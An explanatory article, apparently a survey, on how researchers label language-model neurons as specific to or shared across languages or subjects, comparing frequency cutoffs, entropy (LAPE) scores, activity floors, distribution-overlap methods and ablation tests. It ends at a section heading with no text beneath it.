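# Criteria and thresholds for labelling neurons as domain-specific or shared

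## What is being labelled, and which choices the label rests on

Neuron labelling sorts a language model's neurons, its smallest computing units, by the text they respond to. A researcher runs the model on prompts from several categories (such as mathematics, code and law, or English, French and Chinese), records how strongly each neuron responds, and labels it as specific to one category or shared by several. The resulting counts of "French neurons" or "maths neurons" depend on the researcher's choice of prompts, recorded quantity, score and cutoff, and a different choice can change a neuron's label. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how much labels change with these choices, and on whether a label predicts what the model loses when the neuron is removed.

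Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token position through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The neurons being labelled are in the MLP blocks.

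### The neuron and its activation

Write x for the vector that arrives at one position. In its plain form the block computes

MLP(x) = act(xW₁)W₂

The matrix W₁ turns x into a longer vector. The function act then changes each entry separately; ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of this longer vector, and its activation is the number it outputs at a token position. The activation scales the neuron's row of W₂, and the block's output is the sum of these scaled rows. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version.

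Most current models use a gated block instead. Noam Shazeer set out the main versions in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) (GLU stands for gated linear unit), and *Prox* (2026), a paper on skipping part of the work in MLP blocks, lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use the variant called SwiGLU. A gated block has an extra matrix, W₃, and multiplies two vectors entry by entry (⊙) before W₂ comes in:

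MLP(x) = (act(xW₁) ⊙ xW₃)W₂

Each neuron has two values that could count as its activation. One is the gate activation, which is the neuron's entry of act(xW₁). The other is the gate-times-up product, which is the gate activation multiplied by the neuron's entry of xW₃, the "up" value.

Whether a SwiGLU neuron counts as active can depend on whether we measure the gate value or its product with the up value. SwiGLU's activation function, SiLU, resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Suppose "active" means "above zero" and the up value is −3. If the gate's input is 2, SiLU turns it into about 1.76 and the product is about −5.3, so the neuron is active at the gate but inactive at the product. If the gate's input is −1, the gate value is about −0.27 and the product is about 0.81, so the neuron is inactive at the gate but active at the product. A neuron with a large negative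 product still affects the output, because it subtracts its output vector instead of adding it (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

Tang and colleagues read the gate. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, read the product and discard its sign, while Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, keeps the sign. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gate was positive about 25% of the time and the product about 50%. The product's figure was close to 50% in every language, so a rule based on how often a neuron is positive would find little difference between languages. When the experimenters used Tang and colleagues' score to pick neurons from the gate of Llama-3.1-8B and then overwrote the gate, they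 did 22.8 times as much damage to the neurons' own language as to the others. When they picked neurons from the product but still overwrote the gate, the ratio was 4.5.

Either definition of "activation" is defensible. The product is the value passed to the rest of the network, but zero is a more natural threshold at the gate. Two studies that both report "the activation" may therefore have recorded different quantities.

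### From prompts to a label

Most labelling studies follow the same steps, and each one contains a choice.

1. **Sort prompts into categories.** A category is whatever group of prompts the researcher defines, such as a language or a subject (researchers often call a subject a "domain"). This can settle the result by itself. Armstrong and colleagues applied one measure and one cutoff to the same three models twice. With four academic subjects as the categories, none of 939,008 neurons passed. With English, code, Spanish and Chinese, between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons did.

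2. **Record activations.** Many studies keep every token position. Wilam, who studies elements of the programming language Python, keeps one position per prompt: the first token of the element in question.

3. **Decide what counts as active.** The activity cutoff is the value above which a neuron counts as active on a token. Tang and colleagues set it at zero. Studies that work with average strength have no need of this step.

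4. **Reduce the record to one number per neuron and category.** This is usually either the activation frequency, meaning the share of tokens on which the neuron was active, or the mean activation. Tang and colleagues computed frequencies from 100 million tokens per language. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, averaged the size of the product over the tokens of each prompt and then over 800 prompts per dataset.

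5. **Compute a score.** The score turns a neuron's category numbers into a single value. Language activation probability entropy (LAPE), the score of Tang and colleagues, is low when a neuron's activity piles up in one or two categories. A selectivity index compares the highest category mean with the average of the rest, and a contrastive mean difference subtracts the mean on comparison prompts from the mean on target prompts. Some researchers score something other than activity. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, multiply the activation by the gradient of the target answer's probability, which estimates how far that probability would fall if the neuron output zero.

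6. **Apply a selection cutoff.** Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also imposed an activity floor, a frequency that a neuron must exceed in at least one language; in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it was .515. Armstrong and colleagues used a fixed score. Onami and colleagues took the top 0.5% for each task, on the grounds that a fixed threshold may suit one task and miss the important neurons of another.

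Every neuron is now specific to one category, shared by some, shared by all, or unlabelled. The proportions depend a good deal on the last step. Tang and colleagues found around 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in the largest LLaMA-2 because they chose to select 1% of neurons. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many language neurons the model has. A fixed score threshold does not set the number in advance, and for academic subjects the number was zero. A rank cutoff can still show how the selected neurons are divided among languages. In this case, 836 were assigned to English and 6,154 to Spanish, with some neurons counted under more than one language.

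### Comparing sets and testing them

Researchers check whether two runs of this procedure agree by measuring the overlap between the neuron sets in one of two ways. The first, for sets of equal size, is the share of one set that also belongs to the other. The second, Jaccard similarity, is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. If two sets of 100 neurons have 50 in common, the first measure gives .50 and the second gives 50/150, or .33.

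Either number should be compared with the level expected by chance. If each set holds 5% of the neurons, two random sets will share about 5% of their members. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied models whose MLP blocks consist of many smaller ones, called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. They took the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain gave sets with 58–74% overlap, while samples from different domains gave 15–24%. Both ranges are well above the 6.25% expected by chance, so the sets for different domains differ but partly overlap. Armstrong and colleagues found Jaccard similarities below .003 between their language and code sets, which for practical purposes means the sets shared no neurons.

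Overlap shows whether a label is repeatable. To test whether the model depends on the neurons for the category in their label, researchers ablate them, replacing each neuron's activation with a fixed value and measuring what the model loses. Zero is the simplest value, but it isn't always neutral, because some neurons are almost never at zero in ordinary text, and setting them to zero gives the rest of the network an input it rarely receives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore mainly uses mean ablation, which substitutes the neuron's average activation over a dataset. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* substitutes the average over the non-target languages. Either way, the result needs a control, since removing any 2% of a network's neurons may do some harm. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the damage caused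 by ablating a random set of the same size.

### Neurons with several meanings, and the uses of a label

A neuron may not have a single meaning for the procedure to find. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the explanations in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A model may track more features of text than it has dimensions, and so store them in overlapping combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. Or it may have enough dimensions but store features in directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if one feature raises neurons 1 and 2, and another raises neuron 1 but lowers neuron 2, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features remain perfectly separable. Two features may also share a neuron by chance, because of the random starting weights.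 Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes in a trained model. Some neurons may only appear polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that a neuron active for both senses of "bank" often encodes just the word.

Reliable labels would help people understand and adapt models. Understanding a model requires parts small enough to reason about, and Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. For adapting a model, labels could show which weights to train and which to leave alone. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes only the neurons specific to a target language, and *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) proposes the same for programming languages.

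Another use is pruning, which deletes neurons to make a model smaller and faster. Siam and colleagues deleted the 10% of neurons in a mathematics model that responded least to maths relative to question answering and small talk, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell only from 94.5% to 92.2%. Zhou and colleagues kept 75% of the neurons in six models, which retained 91–98% of their performance on average. Pruning needs only a rough ranking of which neurons the model can do without. Changing a model's French and nothing else requires much more accurate labels, because editing a shared neuron labelled "French" could also damage other abilities.

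### Four neurons

A small invented example makes the scores easier to compare. It has four neurons and three categories (maths, code and law). Each category has the same number of prompts, and all prompts are the same length. Activations are never negative, as in a plain block with ReLU, and a neuron counts as active on a token when its activation is above zero.

| Neuron | Frequency, maths | Frequency, code | Frequency, law | Mean, maths | Mean, code | Mean, law | Spread |
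|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .60 | .05 | .05 | .90 | .05 | .05 | .50 |
| B | .90 | .85 | .88 | .40 | .40 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| C | .006 | .0002 | .0002 | .012 | .0004 | .0004 | .09 |
| D | .52 | .48 | .03 | 1.00 | .96 | .03 | 1.0 |

Neuron A is active on 60% of maths tokens and 5% of code and law tokens. Its average activation on maths tokens is .90, counting inactive tokens as zeros.

The spread is the standard deviation of the neuron's average activation per prompt, taken over the prompts of all three categories together. Some scores use it and some ignore it. Using it accounts for the very different ranges over which neurons ordinarily vary. As Wilam notes, a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. How the spread is measured also affects which neurons are selected. Wilam measures each neuron's spread separately for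 different kinds of token position and selects the 5% of neurons with the strongest response relative to that spread. When he measured the spread over broader classes of position, the new sets typically shared only 73–87% of their members with the old ones.

Readers may want to write down a label for each of the four neurons at this point: maths, code, law, any two of these, all three, or none.

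## Activation-frequency cutoffs

The simplest labelling rule uses one selection cutoff for activation frequency. A neuron belongs to every category in which its frequency is above the cutoff, and the number of those categories gives the label. Write f(k) for the neuron's frequency in category k, c for the cutoff and K for the number of categories. Then

N = the number of categories k with f(k) > c

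A neuron is unlabelled if N = 0, specific if N = 1, shared by some if 1 < N < K, and shared by all if N = K. The labels of the four example neurons change with the cutoff as follows.

| Cutoff | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | maths | all three | unlabelled | maths |
| .40 | maths | all three | unlabelled | maths and code |
| .04 | all three | all three | unlabelled | maths and code |
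| .001 | all three | all three | maths | all three |

With a cutoff of .50, neuron D counts as a maths neuron because its maths frequency (.52) is just above the cutoff and its code frequency (.48) is just below. With a cutoff of .40, it is shared by maths and code. Neuron A is active twelve times as often on maths as on code or law, but with a cutoff of .04 it is shared by all categories, because being active on 5% of tokens is enough.

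C is even more specific to maths than A, since it is active thirty times as often on maths as elsewhere. But C is active so rarely that it is labelled a maths neuron only when the cutoff is below .006, and A loses that label once the cutoff is below .05, so no single cutoff labels both as maths neurons.

One advantage of the rule is that anyone can check a label by looking at a handful of frequencies. Another is that it lets a neuron belong to several domains, so a researcher doesn't have to force D into either maths or code.

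The rule does not account for how strongly a neuron responds. B's mean activation is five times as high on law as on maths or code, yet B is "shared by all" in every row of the table. The rule also does not account for how far a frequency is from the cutoff. At a cutoff of .50, A and D get the same label, although A is active on 5% of code tokens and D on 48%.

### Tokens, prompts and sentences

Researchers compute activation frequency over different units, and the choice of unit changes what "shared" means.

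In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) fed a 7-billion-parameter maths model written answers to maths problems in ten languages. For each neuron and language, they computed an activation frequency, the share of answer tokens on which the neuron's gate activation was positive. A frequency counts as high if it is in the top 5% of all frequencies, taken over every neuron and language together. A neuron is labelled "language-specific" if its frequency is high in one language, "language-related" if it is high in two to nine, and "general" if it is high in all ten. They added the middle label because an earlier split into specific and general neurons did not cover neurons that are active in several languages but not all.

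Zhang and colleagues filter neurons before applying the count. They keep the 1% with the lowest values of a score that combines entropy (see the next section) with the neuron's highest frequency. Only these neurons can be called specific or related.

English had only 46 specific and 603 related neurons in this model, while the other languages averaged 613 and 2,006. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English shares its neurons with almost every other language, so that most of them count as general. If they are right, a category with few labelled neurons may still have many neurons that respond to it but also respond to the other categories.

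Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, take one reading per prompt. They give a model the same example in ten languages and look only at the last token, where the model is about to produce its answer. A neuron is active if its value there is above zero. Each neuron then gets one of four labels for that example:

- **All-shared:** active in all ten languages.
- **Partial-shared:** active in two to nine.
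- **Specific:** active in exactly one.
- **Non-activated:** active in none.

Wang and colleagues repeat this for every example and average the proportions. For the model BLOOMZ-7B, on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, 9.9% of neurons were all-shared, 10.3% partial-shared, 3.1% specific and 76.7% non-activated. The partial-shared group grew when they went from three languages to nine. Some growth is expected from the definitions, because with each added language, an all-shared neuron may turn out to be inactive in the new language and a specific neuron may turn out to be active in it.

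Almost no neuron kept the same label across all the examples in a task. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neuron's type depends on the meaning of the input. It may well, but much of the switching would happen even if each neuron's activation frequencies were fixed. Neuron A, for example, is active with probabilities of .60, .05 and .05 in our three categories. If we take one reading in each category, A will be labelled maths-specific about 54% of the time and non-activated about 36% of the time. Over hundreds of examples, only a neuron that is nearly always on or nearly always off in each category can keep one label.

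The non-activated label is especially temporary. Fewer than 10% of the neurons with this label stayed inactive on every example in a task of naming countries' capitals. When Wang and colleagues looked at every token of an input instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout.

Labels based on many tokens are more stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their procedure on a second set of maths problems, the overlap with the original sets was 80.7% for specific neurons and 92.3% for related ones. But Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as shared if it is often active in several languages, whatever the text is about, whereas Wang and colleagues require it to be active at the same point in translations of the same text.

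A researcher could also count a prompt as active if the neuron is active on at least one of its tokens. This makes neurons look much more shared. If a neuron is active on a fraction p of tokens, and tokens are independent, it will be active somewhere in a 50-token prompt with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

On law text, neuron A has a p of .05 and a probability of 92%, and neuron D has a p of .03 and a probability of 78%. With a cutoff of .50, both count as shared by all three categories, although both were maths-specific when counted by tokens. Activity in real text tends to come in bursts, which would lower these probabilities, but longer prompts still make a "shared" label more likely.

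*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule that a neuron must be active on every sentence in a language's sample. This is in effect a frequency cutoff of 100%, measured over sentences. A neuron can still be assigned to several languages.

Requiring a neuron to be active on every sentence is the strictest possible test for any one neuron. With one reading per sentence, a neuron that is active 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing on 100 sentences. All four example neurons would almost certainly fail in every category, including B. Yet Rahmanisa and colleagues got large sets that overlapped heavily between languages, more so than the sets they selected by entropy. The rule requires constant activity in one language but doesn't require inactivity in the others, so it favours neurons that are always active,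 and the label "shared" means little more than that.

### Is zero the right activity cutoff?

All three groups set the activity cutoff for these counts at zero. This is a natural choice for ReLU because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero and so adds nothing to the block's output.

Most current models use SiLU or a similar function called GELU, which Gerstner and Schütze list for Google's Gemma models. For an input z, the two functions are

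SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is at most z.

A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input exceeds a fixed threshold of zero. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) treats a GELU neuron as the average of many such neurons whose thresholds come from a bell curve centred on zero. An input of −0.5 exceeds about 31% of those thresholds, so the output is −0.5 × 0.31, or about −0.15. A GELU neuron therefore has no sharp point at which it turns off.

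SiLU and GELU are positive exactly when their input is positive, so a cutoff at zero tests the sign of the input. A neuron below the cutoff may still contribute to the output. Negative values are small (SiLU never goes below about −0.28), but in a gated block the up value multiplies them and can make them larger. Wang and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution as the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. On the sentence-inference task, the neurons they call non-activated made a substantial total contribution because there were so many of them. In a ReLU model, those neurons would have contributed nothing by definition.

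*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models use these negative values. In each layer, the researchers picked the neurons whose inputs on ordinary text were distributed least like a bell curve. They then replaced those neurons' negative inputs with zero and left the positive ones alone, so that anything below the usual activity cutoff contributed nothing. Doing this to 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5% of neurons.

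The damage was also selective. Changing the selected 1% of neurons in this way sharply reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while changing a random 1% did not. Kong and colleagues then applied the same change to the neurons with the most bell-shaped inputs. They had to alter 20–50% of each layer, depending on the model, to raise perplexity by the same amount, and this impaired the models' grammatical judgement much less. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, however, the broader change raised Llama's error rate by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the selected 1%.

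The result shows that a cutoff at zero can miss very important neurons, but it concerns a small and unusual group, so it doesn't show that the cutoff mislabels most of a model. Language labels have the same problem. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons by comparing whole distributions, and 63–72% of the English neurons it selects have a negative average activation on English text.

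A percentile cutoff is the usual alternative. The neuron counts as active on a token when its value is in, say, the top 10% of some pool of values. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, use the 90th percentile, which is stricter than zero in Llama 3.1, where zero falls between the 75th and 90th percentiles. This avoids giving zero a special status, but the researcher now has to choose the pool, and the choice matters:

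- **All neurons in a layer or model.** Neurons that ordinarily produce large values will count as active most often, whatever the text.
- **One neuron's values across all categories.** Every neuron is then active on about 10% of tokens overall, and its frequencies show how that 10% is divided between categories. This makes neurons with different ranges comparable.
- **One neuron's values within one category.** Every frequency is now about 10% by construction, so the frequencies can't distinguish one category from another.

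The selection cutoff has to change along with the activity cutoff. If a neuron is active on 10% of all tokens and there are three categories of equal size, its frequency in any one category can be at most .30. A selection cutoff of .50, which labelled three of our four neurons, would not label any neuron with this level of activity.

### Taking the most active 40%

Another option is to keep the neurons with the most total activity, without setting an activity cutoff. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) does this to run language models on small devices, loading only the neurons that a task needs. It adds up the absolute value of each neuron's activation over all tokens, ranks the neurons in each layer and keeps the top 40%. This measures total strength rather than frequency, so a neuron can qualify with a few very large values, whether positive or negative.

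Kabakibo and colleagues tested whether tasks have their own neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, using question answering, summarization and translation. For each task, they made ten batches of ten prompts and found the top 40% of neurons for each batch. The average overlap between batches from the same task ranged from 58.6% for question answering to 69.5% for summarization, compared with about 24–26% between tasks. They take this gap as evidence that each task uses its own specialised set of neurons.

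These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance, which is high when each set contains 40% of the neurons. Two random sets of that size share about 16% of all neurons, which is 40% of either set. Together they cover 64% of the neurons, so their Jaccard similarity is .16/.64, or 25%. Kabakibo and colleagues don't say which measure they use.

The overlap within tasks is above chance on either measure, but the 24–26% overlap between tasks is not. If that figure is a share of one set, it is well below the 40% expected by chance, which would mean the tasks use systematically different neurons. If it is a Jaccard similarity, it is almost exactly what two random selections would give.

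Neither reading fits another result in the same paper. Using 100 prompts per task and the same 40% cutoff, Kabakibo and colleagues report an overlap of 68–72% between pairs of tasks and about 60% across all three. A different overlap measure doesn't explain the difference, because if 68–72% is a share of one set, the Jaccard similarity is about 52–56%, still twice the lower figure. The higher figures are also about as large as the overlap within a single task, although that comparison used batches of only ten prompts, which makes each set noisier.

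The 24–26% figure is therefore weak evidence for task-specific neurons. A 40% cutoff is also a poor way to find them, because three sets that each contain 40% of the neurons must overlap. Imprecision matters less for Kabakibo and colleagues' purpose, because a device that loads some unnecessary neurons wastes only a little memory.

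## Entropy of activation frequencies

No single frequency cutoff could label both A and C as maths neurons, because A is active a hundred times as often as C. An entropy score avoids this problem because it measures only how a neuron's activity is divided between categories, regardless of how active the neuron is overall. The best-known version is LAPE, by Tang and colleagues, which many later studies of language neurons use or try to improve on.

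### Calculating the score

LAPE starts from a neuron's activation frequency in each category, f(k). Dividing each frequency by their sum gives the neuron's shares, which add up to one:

s(k) = f(k) / [f(1) + … + f(K)]

LAPE is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −Σ s(k) × ln s(k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The score is zero when all the activity falls in one category and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the activity is spread evenly. For three categories, the maximum is 1.10. Neuron A's frequencies of .60, .05 and .05 become shares of .857, .071 and .071, which contribute .13, .19 and .19, for a score of .51.

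| Neuron | Share, maths | Share, code | Share, law | LAPE | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .86 | .07 | .07 | .51 | 1.7 |
| B | .34 | .32 | .33 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| C | .94 | .03 | .03 | .28 | 1.3 |
| D | .50 | .47 | .03 | .80 | 2.2 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the entropy. It gives the number of categories that would produce the same entropy if the neuron divided its activity evenly among them.

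C has the lowest entropy, so LAPE ranks it as the most specific of the four neurons, even though it is hardly ever active. Entropy is also hardest to estimate for neurons that rarely activate, because the estimate is based on only a few activations.

### The activity floor

Tang and colleagues exclude neurons like C with an activity floor. They pool the frequencies of every neuron in every language and set the floor at the 95th percentile, which is .515 for the largest LLaMA-2. A, B and D reach this floor at least in maths, but C falls far short. With C excluded, A has the lowest entropy, so the criterion depends on the floor as well as the entropy.

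The order of the two steps also matters. Tang and colleagues describe selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy before applying the floor. If we picked one of our four neurons this way, we would choose C and then discard it, whereas applying the floor first would give us A. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applies the floor first, as does *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, a public script for computing LAPE. The original counts also fit this order. About 23,000 neurons is 1% of 2.29 million, so the floor can't have removed many neurons after the selection.

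With seven languages, a floor at the 95th percentile keeps between 5% and 35% of neurons. It keeps 5% if the same neurons have high frequencies in every language, and 35% if each neuron it keeps has a high frequency in only one. The final 1% comes from these neurons.

The same threshold decides which languages a selected neuron belongs to, so D's label still depends on where the threshold is set, as it does with a simple frequency cutoff. A threshold of .515 makes D a maths neuron only. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, applied the 95th-percentile rule to two other models and got thresholds of .531 and .554, either of which would leave D with no label. They describe LAPE as highly dependent on its thresholds, and *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a paper on steering models towards a chosen language, notes that it is also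 sensitive to the definition of "active".

An alternative is to compare a neuron's frequencies with its own maximum. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) do this for sparse autoencoder features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using many more units, few of them active at once. A feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. It then belongs to every language in which its frequency is at least half its maximum. For our neurons, the half-maximum rule assigns A to maths, D to maths and code, and B to all three domains, while the 10% floor excludes C. Andrylie and colleagues kept only features that belonged to a single language, which left 540 of about two million in Llama 3.2 1B.

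### The original tests

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with other ways of choosing 1% of the neurons or weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They set the selection for one language to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on all seven. With LAPE, the damage fell mainly on the language in the label. The alternatives did worse:

- A frequency-only rule, which selected neurons active on more than 95% of a language's tokens, gave no clear language pattern. Like the every-sentence rule described earlier, it favours neurons that are nearly always active.
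- Entropy computed from mean activations instead of frequencies caused more damage across languages. For example, removing the Indonesian neurons also harmed Spanish.
- A rule based on how much each weight changed when the model was trained further on one language showed no clear pattern either.

The mean-activation version reflects B's strong response to law, giving B a score of .80 instead of 1.10. But a few very large values can dominate a mean. Means can also be negative in a SiLU model like LLaMA-2, and entropy isn't defined for negative shares.

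In a second test, Tang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter model questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Related languages were harder to separate. Removing the Spanish neurons affected French at least as much as Spanish, lowering the French rating by 1.62 points and the Spanish rating by 1.50.

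English got 836 neurons, while every other language got between about 5,000 and 6,200. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training text, and Tang and colleagues speculate that the dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Their layer-by-layer counts for another model, BLOOM, give this some support, adding up to about 450 neurons for English, which was a third of its training text, and about 2,800 for Indonesian, which was 1.4%. However, Vietnamese was only 3% of the text and had about 550 neurons, so training share can't be the whole explanation. LAPE may also fail to detect many English neurons, as the distribution-based results below suggest.

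### Overall activity and shared neurons

Once two neurons have passed the floor, LAPE ignores any difference in how active they are. A neuron with a highest frequency of .52 gets the same score as one with a highest frequency of .95 if their shares are the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the highest frequency:

score = LAPE − λ × max f(k)

A lower score still means a more language-specific neuron. The weight λ is set automatically for each model, at a value that excludes neurons active in all languages from the selected group.

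*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that this procedure gave a λ of .341 for Llama-3.1-8B and .441 for Qwen3-4B. With the first value, C still beats A, .27 to .30. With the second, A wins with .24. The extra term reduces the advantage of rare neurons but doesn't always remove it, so Zhang and colleagues still need their count of high frequencies to exclude C.

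The adjustment seems to help. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons chosen by the adjusted score did 126 times as much damage to their own language as to the others, compared with 22.8 times for LAPE. Part of this gain may come from choosing fewer neurons (1,814, compared with 4,587 for LAPE), since a smaller set can be more selective.

A low entropy also doesn't mean a neuron is specific to one language. With seven languages, the maximum entropy is 1.95. LAPE can't distinguish a neuron that divides its activity equally between two languages from one with 85% of its activity in one language and 2.5% in each of the other six, because both have an entropy of about 0.69.

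Many of the neurons that LAPE selects are shared between languages. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, the roughly 23,000 selected neurons have about 34,500 language labels, an average of 1.5 each. Tang and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each language's total.

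This is partly a naming problem. Tang and colleagues say they are looking for neurons that favour one or two languages, and the three-way scheme of Zhang and colleagues separates the two kinds after selection. The score also depends on which languages are in the comparison (see "How many prompts, and which ones"). Without Danish, many of those Swedish neurons would look specific to Swedish.

### Comparing whole distributions

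Neither the floor nor the extra term helps with B, which any score based on frequencies will treat as shared. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* drops the distinction between active and inactive and compares the full range of a neuron's values, including negative ones. The method has five steps:

1. Record the neuron's gate activation on 100,000 tokens in each language, and draw a histogram of the values for each language.

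2. Measure how much the histograms overlap for every pair of languages. If p and q are the two distributions, the overlap is ∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common.

3. Split the languages into two groups that are as distinct as possible. For each possible split, find the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other, and choose the split for which this number is smallest.

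4. Keep the neuron if that number is no higher than a cutoff. The main experiments set the cutoff at the 1st percentile of the overlaps computed across all neurons, which was .40 in Llama-3.1-8B.

5. Label the neuron with the smaller group. If the group has one member, the neuron is a single-language neuron, and otherwise it is a multi-language neuron.

Suppose B's values on maths and code overlap by .90, and its values on law overlap with either by .20. If law is separated from the other two, the largest overlap between the groups is .20, while any other split gives .90. The method therefore labels B a law neuron, which none of the frequency scores could do. It also rejects C without an activity floor, because C is at zero on more than 99% of tokens in every category, so its distributions overlap by at least .99.

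If D's values on maths and code are similarly distributed, the best split again separates law from the other domains, with an overlap slightly above .50. A cutoff loose enough to admit D would label it a law neuron, although it is almost never active on law. "Specific to law" would then mean that the neuron behaves differently on law, whether it is more or less active there.

The method selected 3,626 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, of which 2,972 were single-language. LAPE selected 4,587 neurons for the same seven languages in the same model. Only 989 of the single-language neurons were also in LAPE's set, a Jaccard similarity of .15.

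To compare the two sets, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured how much worse the model predicted text in the neuron's own language. Averaged over the seven languages, the damage per neuron was 4.9 times as large for the new method's neurons as for LAPE's. Moving randomly chosen neurons equally far from their usual values did only about 1% as much damage. The neurons that both methods chose were the most selective, and replacing their activations harmed their own language about 200 times as much as the others. The ratio was 75 for neurons that only the new method chose and 5 for those that only LAPE chose.

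For the same number of neurons, the new method was 4–8 times as selective as LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.1–1.9 times as selective as the adjusted score of Zhang and colleagues. A simple frequency score that accounts for overall activity therefore achieves much of the improvement over LAPE. The new method's advantage over the adjusted score was larger in the smaller SmolLM3-3B, at 2.6–3.5 times.

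The clearest gain was for English. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to it, and replacing their activations raised the model's loss on English (its average prediction error) by only .004. The new method found 188, and replacing their activations raised the loss by 1.47. Most of the 188 respond to English as D does to law. Their average activation is near zero on English (.05) and positive on other languages (.69).

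These quiet neurons also affect which language the model writes. When the researchers tried to switch its output from English to each of six other languages, they succeeded about 75% of the time using the English neurons with negative averages on English text, and 1% of the time using LAPE's English neurons. LAPE's neurons were better for switching into English, with a success rate of 97% against 71%.

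However, setting all 188 neurons to zero raised the loss on English by only .011. Their normal value on English text is already close to zero, so this hardly changes them. Performance on English seems to depend on these neurons staying near zero, rather than on what they contribute when active.

The choice of replacement value also affects the overall comparison. According to the paper's figures, setting neurons to zero reduces the new method's advantage over LAPE in damage per neuron from 4.9 times to about 2.4 times. Its total damage, averaged over languages, is then slightly smaller than LAPE's. The 4.9 times figure therefore depends on a replacement value that favours the new method.

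Chinese had the opposite result from English. LAPE assigned it 715 neurons, but the new method found just 27 specific to Chinese alone and 376 shared with other languages. The largest shared group was 232 neurons specific to Chinese and Japanese. Replacing the activations of this group raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, while replacing those of the 27 Chinese-only neurons had almost no effect. A Chinese–Japanese group also appeared in SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and the multilingual model Aya-23-8B. Tang and colleagues had already suggested that the two languages overlap because they share many written characters.

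Using between 50 and 800 histogram bins left the single-language set almost unchanged. Replacing the overlap with other measures with a fixed maximum also changed the set little, giving Jaccard similarities of .92–.99 with the original. Measures that grow with the size of the difference between activations changed it much more, lowering the similarity to .47–.58, because they favour neurons with a wide range of values.

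### Programming languages, images and parts of speech

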